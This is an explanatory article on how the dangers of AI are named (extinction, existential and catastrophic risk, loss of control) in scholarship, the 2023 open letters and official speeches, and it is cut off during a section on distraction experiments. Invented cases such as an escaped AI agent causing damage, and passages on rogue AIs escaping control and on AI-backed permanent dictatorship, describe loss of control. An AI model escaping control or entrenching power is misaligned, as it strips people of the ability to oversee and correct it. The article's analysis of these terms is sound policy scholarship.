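# Extinction, existential risk, catastrophic risk and loss of control: how the dangers of AI are named in statements, laws and advocacy

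## What do the competing terms mean?

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could do very large-scale harm, but they have never agreed on what to call the danger. Some speak of extinction or existential risk. Legislators in the United States have written bills about catastrophic risk, and companies and governments also use "severe harm" and "loss of control". The terms overlap but are not synonyms. Someone who thinks AI will never kill everybody can still expect it to cause a disaster that kills millions, or to help a dictator hold power forever.

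The term a speaker picks frames a risk by putting one outcome, cause or victim first. If a terrorist got a chatbot's help in making a virus, calling this an AI risk would direct attention to rules for AI companies, while calling it bioterrorism would direct attention to laboratories and the police. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's vocabulary, argues that terms bring analogies with them and that these shape what policymakers look for. The review mostly covers words for AI itself, such as "frontier AI", so it supports the same claim about words for risk only by analogy. A term in a statute also helps determine who must obey the law, and courts in many countries give it its ordinary meaning, which may not be the one experts had in mind. Numbers in a law can also become outdated. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a high-performance computer by a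 processing speed that officials had to revise six times within a decade.

### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its current meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope, or how many people they threaten, and by intensity, or how badly they would affect each person. Endurable risks include a stolen car at the personal scale, a recession at the local scale and a thinner ozone layer at the global scale. More intense risks, which he called terminal, include a fatal car crash for one person and genocide for a people. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

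Bostrom's "terminal" risks can include fates that the victim survives. His examples for a single person include a life sentence and permanent severe brain injury, so from the start a disaster that humanity survives could count as existential. The bar is still high. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable on this scheme, because humanity could eventually recover, and a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be existential either. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and complains that it moves planetary-scale violence into a lesser class. Bostrom did write that an endurable risk can still be unacceptable and serious. Even with that caveat, having a separate word for one class of disaster may make the others sound minor.

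Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, refined the wording. An existential risk now threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, failing that, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Premature means before technological maturity, the point at which humanity has nearly all the productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly get. The word "desirable" rules out a future that is long and technically brilliant but wretched. He also lists four kinds of existential risk:

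- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity;
- flawed realization, in which it gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there with good prospects and later loses them for good.

In every class but extinction, people could live on.

Bostrom sets existential risks apart because of the size of the future at stake. He quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit believed that most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors could still have a history far longer than the few thousand years of civilization so far. Bostrom calculates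 that if a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10^16 lives, or ten million billion. Cutting the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives on average.

The sum depends on Bostrom's stated assumption that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who rejects that assumption can still fear an existential catastrophe, but has less reason to rank it so far above a war that kills half of humanity. Such arguments are central to longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, and longtermism's reputation later affected how people saw the term "existential risk".

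Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This covers extinction without naming it, since an extinct species has no potential left. It also covers a collapse from which civilization never recovers and what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form. Such a dystopia is a case of lock-in, a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that nobody can change any more. In a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord extends "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans create.

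Ord leaves vague how much of humanity's potential must be lost in an existential catastrophe, but he means that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post that compares the definitions, quotes him on this. An existential catastrophe need not look like a disaster. Ord would count humanity irrevocably giving up new technology, if its potential was far greater than its present state, and he compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child.

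Convergence Analysis also complains that writers confuse an existential catastrophe with an existential risk, which is the chance that such a catastrophe happens. One paper on pandemics gave the odds of a pandemic "causing an existential risk", which makes little sense, since any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction, however small. Such a risk can exist even when the catastrophe is impossible. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people feared at the time that it would ignite the atmosphere, and risk in his sense depends on what people know when they act.

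### Global catastrophic risk

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), a collection of essays on dangers from natural disasters to AI, gives the wider term "global catastrophic risk" a deliberately loose definition. It covers any risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale" (quoted by Convergence Analysis), whether or not humanity could recover. The book also gives a rough size, which Seth Baum (2009) reports in a review as about 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

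"Catastrophic risk" can mean something much smaller than "global catastrophic risk". In US AI bills it is a legal category, defined by sums of money thousands of times lower.

### Loss of control and severe harm

Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe are outcomes, while loss of control is a condition in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. After that, the system might do little before its operators switch off the power, or it might kill everyone.

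Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps how AI disasters could unfold in three stages: the hazard (a potential source of harm), the event and the consequence. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent such as a virus, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin lists loss of control, divided into a sudden and a gradual kind, as a catastrophic risk alongside these weapons and cyberattacks. These terms all describe how harm could come about, but they don't specify how many people would die.

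Loss of control can be an outcome as well as a condition if it lasts. If people could never regain control of the AI systems that ran the world, humanity would have lost the ability to decide its own future. Writers on AI call this disempowerment, and under Ord's definition it could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Definitions of loss of control differ on how large and how lasting it must be, so an estimate of its probability means little unless the speaker says which definition they are using.

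"Severe harm" has no fixed scale. In ordinary English, it can include an injury to one person, such as a broken hip. Some AI companies and international commitments use the phrase for the worst outcomes they promise to prevent, but they don't always quantify them. Two governments can therefore promise to prevent severe harm with quite different disasters in mind, which may be part of the phrase's appeal.

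### How the terms apply to four invented events

The table sorts four made-up events. The last involves an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own.

| Event | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Loss of control | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, which then recovers | No | No | Yes | Only if an uncontrolled AI system caused it | Yes |
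| A permanent world dictatorship with few deaths | No | Yes | Yes by the wording, perhaps not by the numbers | Only if nobody can control the AI behind it | Yes, unless harm means deaths |
| The death of everyone | Yes | Yes, with one odd exception | Yes | Only if an uncontrolled AI system caused it | Yes |
| An escaped AI agent does $2 billion of damage | No | No | No | Yes | Depends on who uses the phrase |

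Extinction is a kind of existential catastrophe, and an existential catastrophe is normally a global catastrophe as well. The pandemic would be only a global catastrophe. It would kill about 800 million people, some eighty times Bostrom and Ćirković's rough threshold for that term, but humanity would recover and keep its potential. By the same logic, Parfit's war that kills 99% of people would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt.

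The dictatorship is a case where the terms do not nest. It plainly damages human well-being on a global scale, so it meets the wording of the 2008 definition. But a stable tyranny might kill fewer than 10 million people and do no great economic damage, so anyone using only the numbers would not count it. It also does not necessarily involve loss of control. If the dictators can direct and correct their AI systems, the problem is that the wrong people have control, and that calls for different safeguards. Better methods for making AI obey would not help people living under such a regime and might strengthen it.

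The death of every human might not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because he defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and an AI system that had killed everyone could arguably qualify. Whether the event was existential would then depend on what the AI did afterwards and whether any of it had value. Most people use "extinction" more simply to mean that every human dies, and that is the sense that matters in public debate.

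The escaped agent did $2 billion of damage, one five-thousandth of the $10 trillion mark. Yet it is the only one of the four events whose description is enough to classify it as loss of control, and it might count as catastrophic under some US bills, whose dollar thresholds are below $2 billion. A newspaper could truthfully call it a catastrophic loss of control, and many readers would imagine something far worse.

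### Why "existential catastrophe" has no single meaning

Specialists do not fully agree on this term either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) examines the proposed definitions and finds that most misclassify some important case.

Extinction alone is too narrow for Greaves's purpose, because a permanent collapse or tyranny might be about as bad. One alternative is to define an existential catastrophe by how much value an event actually destroys. But then nobody could be sure at the time that one had happened, since a dictatorship that looks permanent may later fall. Even a trivial act could qualify, such as helping a stranger across the road, if it set off a chain of accidents that ended in a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not absurd.

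Most of the literature refers to lost potential instead, so Greaves asks what potential means. It might mean the value of the best future that remains possible. She objects with the example of a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still possible, so potential in this sense has barely changed, and the takeover would not count as an existential catastrophe. Potential might also mean what humanity could expect if it acted as well as it could. She rejects this too, since lasting tyrannies worry people precisely because nobody expects humanity to act that well.

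Her own answer is expected value, the average value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An existential catastrophe is then an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". Leaving permanence aside for a moment, an event C qualifies if

E(now) − E(C) > α × (E(now) − E(X))

Here E(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is its expected value if C happens, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity dies out at once and painlessly. The fraction α has to be large, and Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% is also reasonable.

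Some invented numbers show how the label can depend on α. Suppose the future is worth 100 as things stand and 0 after painless extinction, and a successful revolt against the dictatorship would restore the full 100. If life under the regime is worth nothing, the 1% chance of a successful revolt leaves an expected value of 1. The loss is 99, which exceeds the threshold whether α is 50% or 90%. If life under the regime is drab but bearable, and worth 30, the expected value is about 31 and the loss about 69. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if α is 90%, so people could agree on every fact about the regime and still disagree about whether to call the takeover an existential catastrophe.

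It also matters whose probabilities go into the average. In a case that Greaves calls Secret lock-in, powerful AI makes a world dictatorship permanent, but only the inner circle knows, and everyone else reasonably hopes to see it fall. If the public then learns the truth, expectations collapse, although the regime is no stronger than before. A definition based on what people expect after hearing the news would count the discovery itself as a catastrophe. Greaves prefers to place the catastrophe at the takeover, and does so by counting what an event would cause, not what it would only reveal. Her definition uses the probabilities that the available evidence supports, so the verdict can depend on who is judging and when.

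Definitions of existential risk also differ on whether the loss must be permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in unrelieved torment, after which life returns to normal. The loss could be as great as that from extinction, but it would not last. She includes the word "permanent" in her definition partly to exclude such cases, because the real dangers under discussion all involve lasting loss. The sadist's century would count under a looser definition, such as the one in *Existential risk*, a glossary entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, which describes a risk of "astronomically large negative consequences for humanity".

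The hardest disagreement is over the standard of value. Greaves uses premature extinction as her benchmark for how bad an existential catastrophe must be, but concedes that extinction is not enormously bad under some moral theories. The implications are unclear if an outcome is bad only when it is bad for someone, and extinction may not be bad at all if relieving suffering matters far more than happiness. Bostrom similarly writes that nobody can judge how serious a risk is before choosing a standard of evaluation. Calling AI an existential risk is therefore partly a moral claim, while saying that AI could kill everyone is a factual claim that people with any moral outlook can assess. This is an advantage of the word "extinction", although the word doesn't cover permanent dictatorship.

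Greaves says her arguments are often far from conclusive. She mainly asks writers to make clear which definition they are using.

### Where recent papers draw the line

Two papers on AI risk, both dated 23 September 2025, do define their terms, but their definitions conflict. Chin uses Ord's definition of existential risk and treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk, which covers widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, treats the two as separate categories. A risk is catastrophic if it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and humanity can eventually recover, and existential if humanity can never recover. Human extinction is therefore a catastrophic risk under Chin's definitions but, strictly speaking, not under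 Grey and Segerie's.

Chin counts deaths, while Grey and Segerie count the people affected. Their examples of catastrophic risk include mass unemployment that destabilizes whole economies, which could qualify with hardly any deaths. They do not hold very firmly to the 10% figure, since the same passage describes catastrophic risks as affecting "millions to billions of people", and a tenth of humanity is about 800 million.

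The definitions differ on how to classify mid-sized events. An AI-assisted attack that killed five million people in one country would be a catastrophe by Chin's definition, but it would fall short of the 2008 book's threshold of 10 million deaths. It would also fall far short of Grey and Segerie's threshold of a tenth of humanity, unless its effects spread far beyond that country.

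## How did "risk of extinction" enter public debate in 2023?

Heads of government began to mention human extinction from AI in 2023, about two decades after philosophers started writing about it. This happened within about seven months, after two American nonprofits each published an appeal for people to sign.

### The pause letter

The first appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

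The letter presents the dangers as questions. Should people let machines flood the media with propaganda, or automate away all the jobs? Should they develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or "risk loss of control of our civilization"? The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear outside the footnotes and the list of signatories. Humanity would presumably be extinct if nonhuman minds replaced it, but a reader could also take the line as a worry about jobs or political power. "Catastrophic" appears once, in a remark about other technologies that society had paused, such as human cloning.

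By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had advised on the text and signed it, and Elon Musk signed too. But Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, noted that few signatures came from the leading AI companies, the ones that would have had to pause.

Besides the pause, people could disagree with the Future of Life Institute's calls for new regulators, watermarks on AI output, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that "not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent". It also explained that some people on the list had never signed, because the letter had leaked on social media before its release and somebody had maliciously added false names.

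### One sentence for everyone

The second appeal came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

More than 350 people had signed when the center released it. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Russell signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's dangers, also signed. Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did Yann LeCun, who led its AI research.

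Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he kept the text short to unite people who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about specific risks or remedies. He said the center had decided against a long list of possible remedies because it would dilute the message. This sounds like a lesson from the pause letter, although he didn't say so.

The center also wanted to create what the statement's preamble calls "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Common knowledge here means that everyone knows a fact and knows that the others know it. A researcher who privately feared extinction but expected colleagues to laugh at the idea had a reason to keep quiet, and if the colleagues felt the same way, they all kept quiet. An anonymous survey could have counted the worried researchers without showing them who the others were. Hendrycks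 described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had only voiced such fears in private, and said that even people in AI wrongly thought there were only a handful of "doomers".

The center first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. The sentence then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed it. The early signatures probably made others feel safer signing.

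### Why "extinction" and not "existential"?

Neither the preamble nor the press release explains why the center wrote "extinction" when specialists usually spoke of existential risk. The center was aware of the wider concept, since its paper *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls extinction only the most obvious existential risk. The organizers chose the plain word for the general public but used the technical term in *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on a forum for people who already followed the subject. There they hoped to bring "AI x-risk" further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in public without seeming absurd.

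In Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Hendrycks says that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", which is likely one reason for using the word "extinction". The plain word also let people sign the statement without accepting any theory of humanity's potential, although it left out the existential catastrophes that people would survive.

Journalists and critics went back to "existential" almost at once. Roose's first sentence is about an "existential threat to humanity". Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who respected some of the signatories but had not signed, replied in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, whose title uses a phrase that is not in the statement.

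### What does the comparison claim?

Taken literally, the sentence only ranks priorities. It doesn't claim that AI is as likely to kill people as a virus, or that it would kill as many as a nuclear war. Pandemics and nuclear war are also odd comparisons for extinction, since humanity has survived every pandemic so far and would probably survive many kinds of nuclear war. Readers can therefore take either the word "extinction" or the comparison as the main point.

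Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the statement because he read its comparison as a request to spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he considered a very low bar. Two days after the release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". Schneier is one of hundreds of signatories, and others may have meant exactly what they signed. But if an experienced writer on technology could misjudge a 22-word text, a signature is weaker evidence of a belief in extinction risk than it seems.

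The center's publicity made the confusion worse. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a comparison of size. In the release itself, however, Hendrycks argued for preparing early and working across borders. He observed that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and concluded that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He also argued that countries had cooperated on nuclear risks and that AI needed the same level of effort. These arguments hold even if AI is much less likely than a virus to cause a disaster.

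### What the sentence leaves out

The words "from AI" don't specify how anyone would die. Hendrycks and colleagues fill this gap in their paper with four sources of catastrophic risk, each of which needs different remedies:

- **Malicious use**, such as a terrorist making a virus with an AI system's help. They suggest restricting access to the most dangerous models and making developers liable for damage.
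- **An AI race**, in which competition pushes companies or armies to cede control to AI systems. They suggest safety regulations, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.
- **Organizational risks**, such as an accidental leak of a dangerous model. They suggest audits and better information security.
- **Rogue AIs**, which pursue goals of their own and escape control. They mostly suggest technical research.

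Some signatories would surely have refused to sign that list. The chief executive of a private AI company, for example, would have had reason to oppose public control of general-purpose AI, and someone who feared terrorists might have seen no need for research on rogue AI.

The sentence also gives no date or probability. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it alongside someone who put it at one in two. Schneier quotes three critics of the statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was still a way off and would require a significant scientific advance. Schneier agreed with them, but nobody could check this from the signatures.

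The verb "mitigate" also made the statement easier to sign, because a company can claim to be reducing a risk while it trains ever larger models. Altman, who favored government licenses for the makers of the most advanced models and an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, could sign without agreeing to stop anything. Bengio and Russell could sign too, although they had just called for a pause. Governments could learn from the statement that the problem was important, but not what to do about it.

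### How the phrase reached official speeches

Earlier official documents used much milder language. The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which governments adopted in 2019, require that AI systems "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety risk", as quoted in the pause letter, a rule that could also apply to ordinary consumer products. In May 2023, shortly before the center released its statement, G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and agreed that rules for digital technologies like AI should be "in line with our shared democratic values", Vincent reported. Neither passage mentions the possibility that AI could kill everyone.

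Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, raised the risk of extinction from AI in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, write that she "literally echoed" the center's warning.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, repeated the warning on 26 October, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He began the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. But he also wanted to be "honest" with the public about the risks, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023). He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons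 easier to build, and that terrorists and criminals could exploit it. He then quoted the center's sentence, attributing it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts, but gave no estimate of his own.

Sunak also linked extinction to loss of control, which the center had not mentioned. Heale (2023) reported in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* that Sunak spoke of humanity "losing control of AI completely" to a superintelligence, with extinction as a possible result. The pause letter had already warned of loss of control, but without mentioning extinction. The governments that met at Bletchley the following week did not adopt Sunak's wording and instead referred to catastrophic harm in their joint declaration.

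### What did the statement achieve?

The pause letter had nearly eighty times as many signatures by early May as the statement had at its launch, but the statement had the people whose names counted most, the heads of the companies building the technology. In its newsletter a week later, the Center for AI Safety also pointed to the signatories' range of fields, from philosophy and law to climate and nuclear science. The center did not take a random sample, so the signatures don't measure how many experts in those fields agreed. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, told Vincent that the statement proved it was "commonly accepted that the threats from AI are real". His claim went too far, because LeCun refused to sign.

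The statement also got attention, but many people already feared AI. The center's press release mentions a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. Governments were also paying attention. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier in May to discuss regulation, and Altman then testified to the Senate.

Effects on policy are much harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), a September press release, credits the pause letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk and lists later developments, including a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. But these also came after ChatGPT had made millions of people aware of what AI could do, so their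 timing doesn't show whether the letter or ChatGPT mattered more. The pause, which the institute wanted most, did not happen.

The speeches by von der Leyen and Sunak are better evidence of influence, because they repeated wording from a known source. They show that the phrase reached powerful people, but not that it changed what those people did. Sunak announced an AI safety institute in the same speech, according to The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023), but he might have founded it anyway.

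Bareis and colleagues go further, arguing that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy decisions. They cite Bengio's appointment in 2024 to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The appointment was a policy decision, but Bengio's scientific standing could explain it without the statement. Their most striking example, Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump, is less convincing. Three years after the statement, the US government still firmly opposed global regulation that might hold back AI, according to *Doomsday tech*, an AFP article published by Prothom Alo.

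In a later comment on the forum announcement, one signatory called the statement the most important one on AI risk to date. The signatory almost always included a slide with its full text and selected names in talks to charities, business leaders and government officials. Journalists have used it similarly. A September 2026 AFP article on whether AI could really kill everyone cited the 2023 statement before any other evidence, then mentioned the objections that such warnings distract from present harms or help AI companies attract investors.

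## What happens when present harms are called existential?

Some critics of the 2023 warnings applied the word "existential" to harms AI was already causing. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, did this in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park.

### Harris's four examples

According to the White House transcript, Harris first named AI-enabled cyberattacks and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often call these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger humanity's existence, and that they demanded global action. She then turned to threats that were already causing harm and that "to many people, also feel existential".

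Harris's first example was an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. "Is that not existential for him?" she asked. She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs (realistic fakes made with AI), and about the family of a young father wrongfully imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Finally, she asked whether it was existential for democracy when a flood of AI-enabled disinformation leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction.

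These cases differ more than the repeated question suggests. A sick man without healthcare may die, so "existential for him" can be literally true. The father's imprisonment resembles the life sentence that Bostrom counted as terminal for one person, although a court could still free him. The deepfakes could do the woman terrible and lasting damage but would not themselves end her life. Democracy can cease to exist while every citizen survives. If it disappeared everywhere and for good, that could be an existential catastrophe even in the technical sense, but Harris made no such claim.

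She had already used "existential" loosely before the four examples, since humanity would very probably recover from a weapon that killed millions. She also didn't mention people losing control of AI, which was the main fear of many who had signed that year's warnings.

Harris concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable.

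### A claim about priority or a new definition?

Harris may have meant only that governments should deal with present harms as well as catastrophic ones, or she may have been redefining "existential" to mean anything that threatens a particular person's life or livelihood.

Most of the evidence supports the first reading. Harris called the present harms "additional threats" and said that they *feel* existential. A White House official told reporters that many people wanted governments to focus overwhelmingly on catastrophic threats, but that Harris believed they "can and must address both categories of harm" (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*). Harris had often asked "existential to whom?", and the official explained that catastrophic risks are existential to humanity, while present harms can feel existential to individuals. This explanation keeps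 the technical meaning of "existential" and adds a personal one.

The second reading is based mainly on the four questions, in which Harris no longer says "feel". But each time she said whom or what the harm was existential for, so a listener could hardly have thought she meant that a man losing his insurance threatened human survival.

She openly set out to define the term "AI safety". The definition had practical consequences because, in the same speech, she announced the United States AI Safety Institute, which was to create standards for testing AI models. If safety meant only the prevention of mass death, the institute could ignore a biased facial recognition system. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay on the quarrel between people who study present harms and people who study future ones, similarly argues that using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that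 discrimination is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

### Earlier uses of the same argument

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, had made much the same argument six months earlier. She was responding to Geoffrey Hinton, who had told CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Google had fired Gebru, a researcher, in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalized people. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker called it "stunning" that anyone would deny that present harms were existential. She said she heard Hinton's remark as "Those aren't existential to me", coming from a rich man whom those harms would never affect.

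Whittaker went further than Harris. She thought that Hinton's fear was "largely kind of made up" and that it distracted people from the handful of corporations that control AI. Hinton called superintelligence a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, but said that these "need to be confronted urgently" (quoted in Häggström, 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

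Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, also applies the vocabulary of existential risk to present harms. She has said that the "x-risk" she worries about is the risk of being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. Six days before Harris spoke, a podcast released an interview in which Buolamwini argued that biased algorithms endanger marginalized people. The episode's page, Center for Humane Technology's *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023), has also appeared as *Why AI Bias Is Existential*, without the "for him" or "for her" that kept Harris's meaning clear. In a radio interview published by WFDD, Buolamwini said that AI systems can "kill us slowly already", a claim about actual deaths that people can check without settling what "existential" means.

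The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that present harms could add up to a catastrophe for all of humanity, which she calls accumulative existential risk, but none of these speakers was making that argument.

### Whose survival counts?

The best reason for stretching the word "existential" is that it makes people ask whose survival is meant. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a paper on global AI governance, questions the habit of treating existential risks as the most important ones, though it does not aim to play them down entirely. It argues that wealthy people in the global North can use this framing to justify more investment in digital technology while ignoring suffering that is already happening elsewhere.

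Extinction would kill the poor along with the rich, so the technical term does not leave them out. But a government that used the term as its only test of importance would rank genocide below extinction and give no weight to the elderly man's insurance. "Existential to whom?" is a good objection to such a test, but it doesn't follow that the word needs a new meaning, since a government can use other tests as well.

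Supporters could also say that the wider meaning builds a larger coalition, because it lets people who fight discrimination and people who fear extinction call for AI safety together. Harris did combine the two causes in one speech, and Sunak told her that evening that it had been "incredibly significant". But he was complimenting her as her host, and there seems to be no direct evidence that her use of "existential" brought anyone into a coalition. It could also have put off people who feared literal extinction and thought she was making light of it. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* connected the two causes without calling present harms existential. It took the danger of extinction seriously and argued that work on present problems could help to prevent it.

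The argument against calling present harms existential is that it makes the word less informative. In the technical sense, an existential risk threatens all of humanity with damage that nobody could repair afterwards. Harris's cases concern individuals, and their harms can be remedied at least while the victims are alive. An insurer can reinstate the man's plan, and a court can free the father and order compensation. If the man dies while his appeal is pending, that loss is also irreversible, but the authorities can still learn from the mistake and protect the next patient, whereas nobody would be left to do so after extinction.

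This difference affects how much risk a regulator should accept. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, argue that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million has a serious accident, and they offer this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from "species-threatening AI". No health insurer could plausibly keep its wrongful denials to one in ten million, whether it used software or human clerks. A regulator who took "existential" to mean the same thing in both cases would either set a standard that insurers could not meet or set one far too low for companies whose systems might threaten everyone.

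On balance, Harris's question works better than a new definition of "existential" would. It challenges people to say why one kind of harm should come first, and the words "for him" prevent most of the confusion. Headlines and laws are likely to drop those words. Calling present harms "existential" there causes confusion and adds little, because terms such as "discrimination" and "wrongful arrest" already describe the harms more precisely.

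### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

The quarrel over the word rests on a factual claim that talk of extinction takes attention away from the harm AI is doing now. That claim is older than the 2023 statement. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, reported the worry that stories about superintelligence and existential risk might distract from pressing issues.

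The best-known version of the claim is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As quoted by Price and Connelly, it concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", whereas serious discussion of actual risks is. The editorial also argued that such narratives suited technology companies and hindered regulation. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar argument that August in *Scientific American*, in "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". They wrote that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and that AI's potential to wipe out humanity was imaginary.

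In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, the critics Schneier had quoted, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and pointed to the continuing pandemic, the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine and climate change. Their argument doesn't depend on the danger being imaginary. They wrote that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centers at once, which those leaders had not done.

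Price and Connelly thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. But they were answering the simplest form of the claim, since a parliamentary committee with only one free afternoon may still have to choose between two concerns.

Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, describes two ways that warnings about extinction could affect work on discrimination. If all work on AI's dangers draws on a fixed pool of attention and money, any gain for work on extinction comes at the expense of work on discrimination. But the warnings might also enlarge the pool by making people take AI's dangers more seriously, and some of the gain could go to those who work on discrimination. It is impossible to tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

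### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran the most direct test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). It consisted of three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All 10,800 participants came from the survey platform Prolific, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

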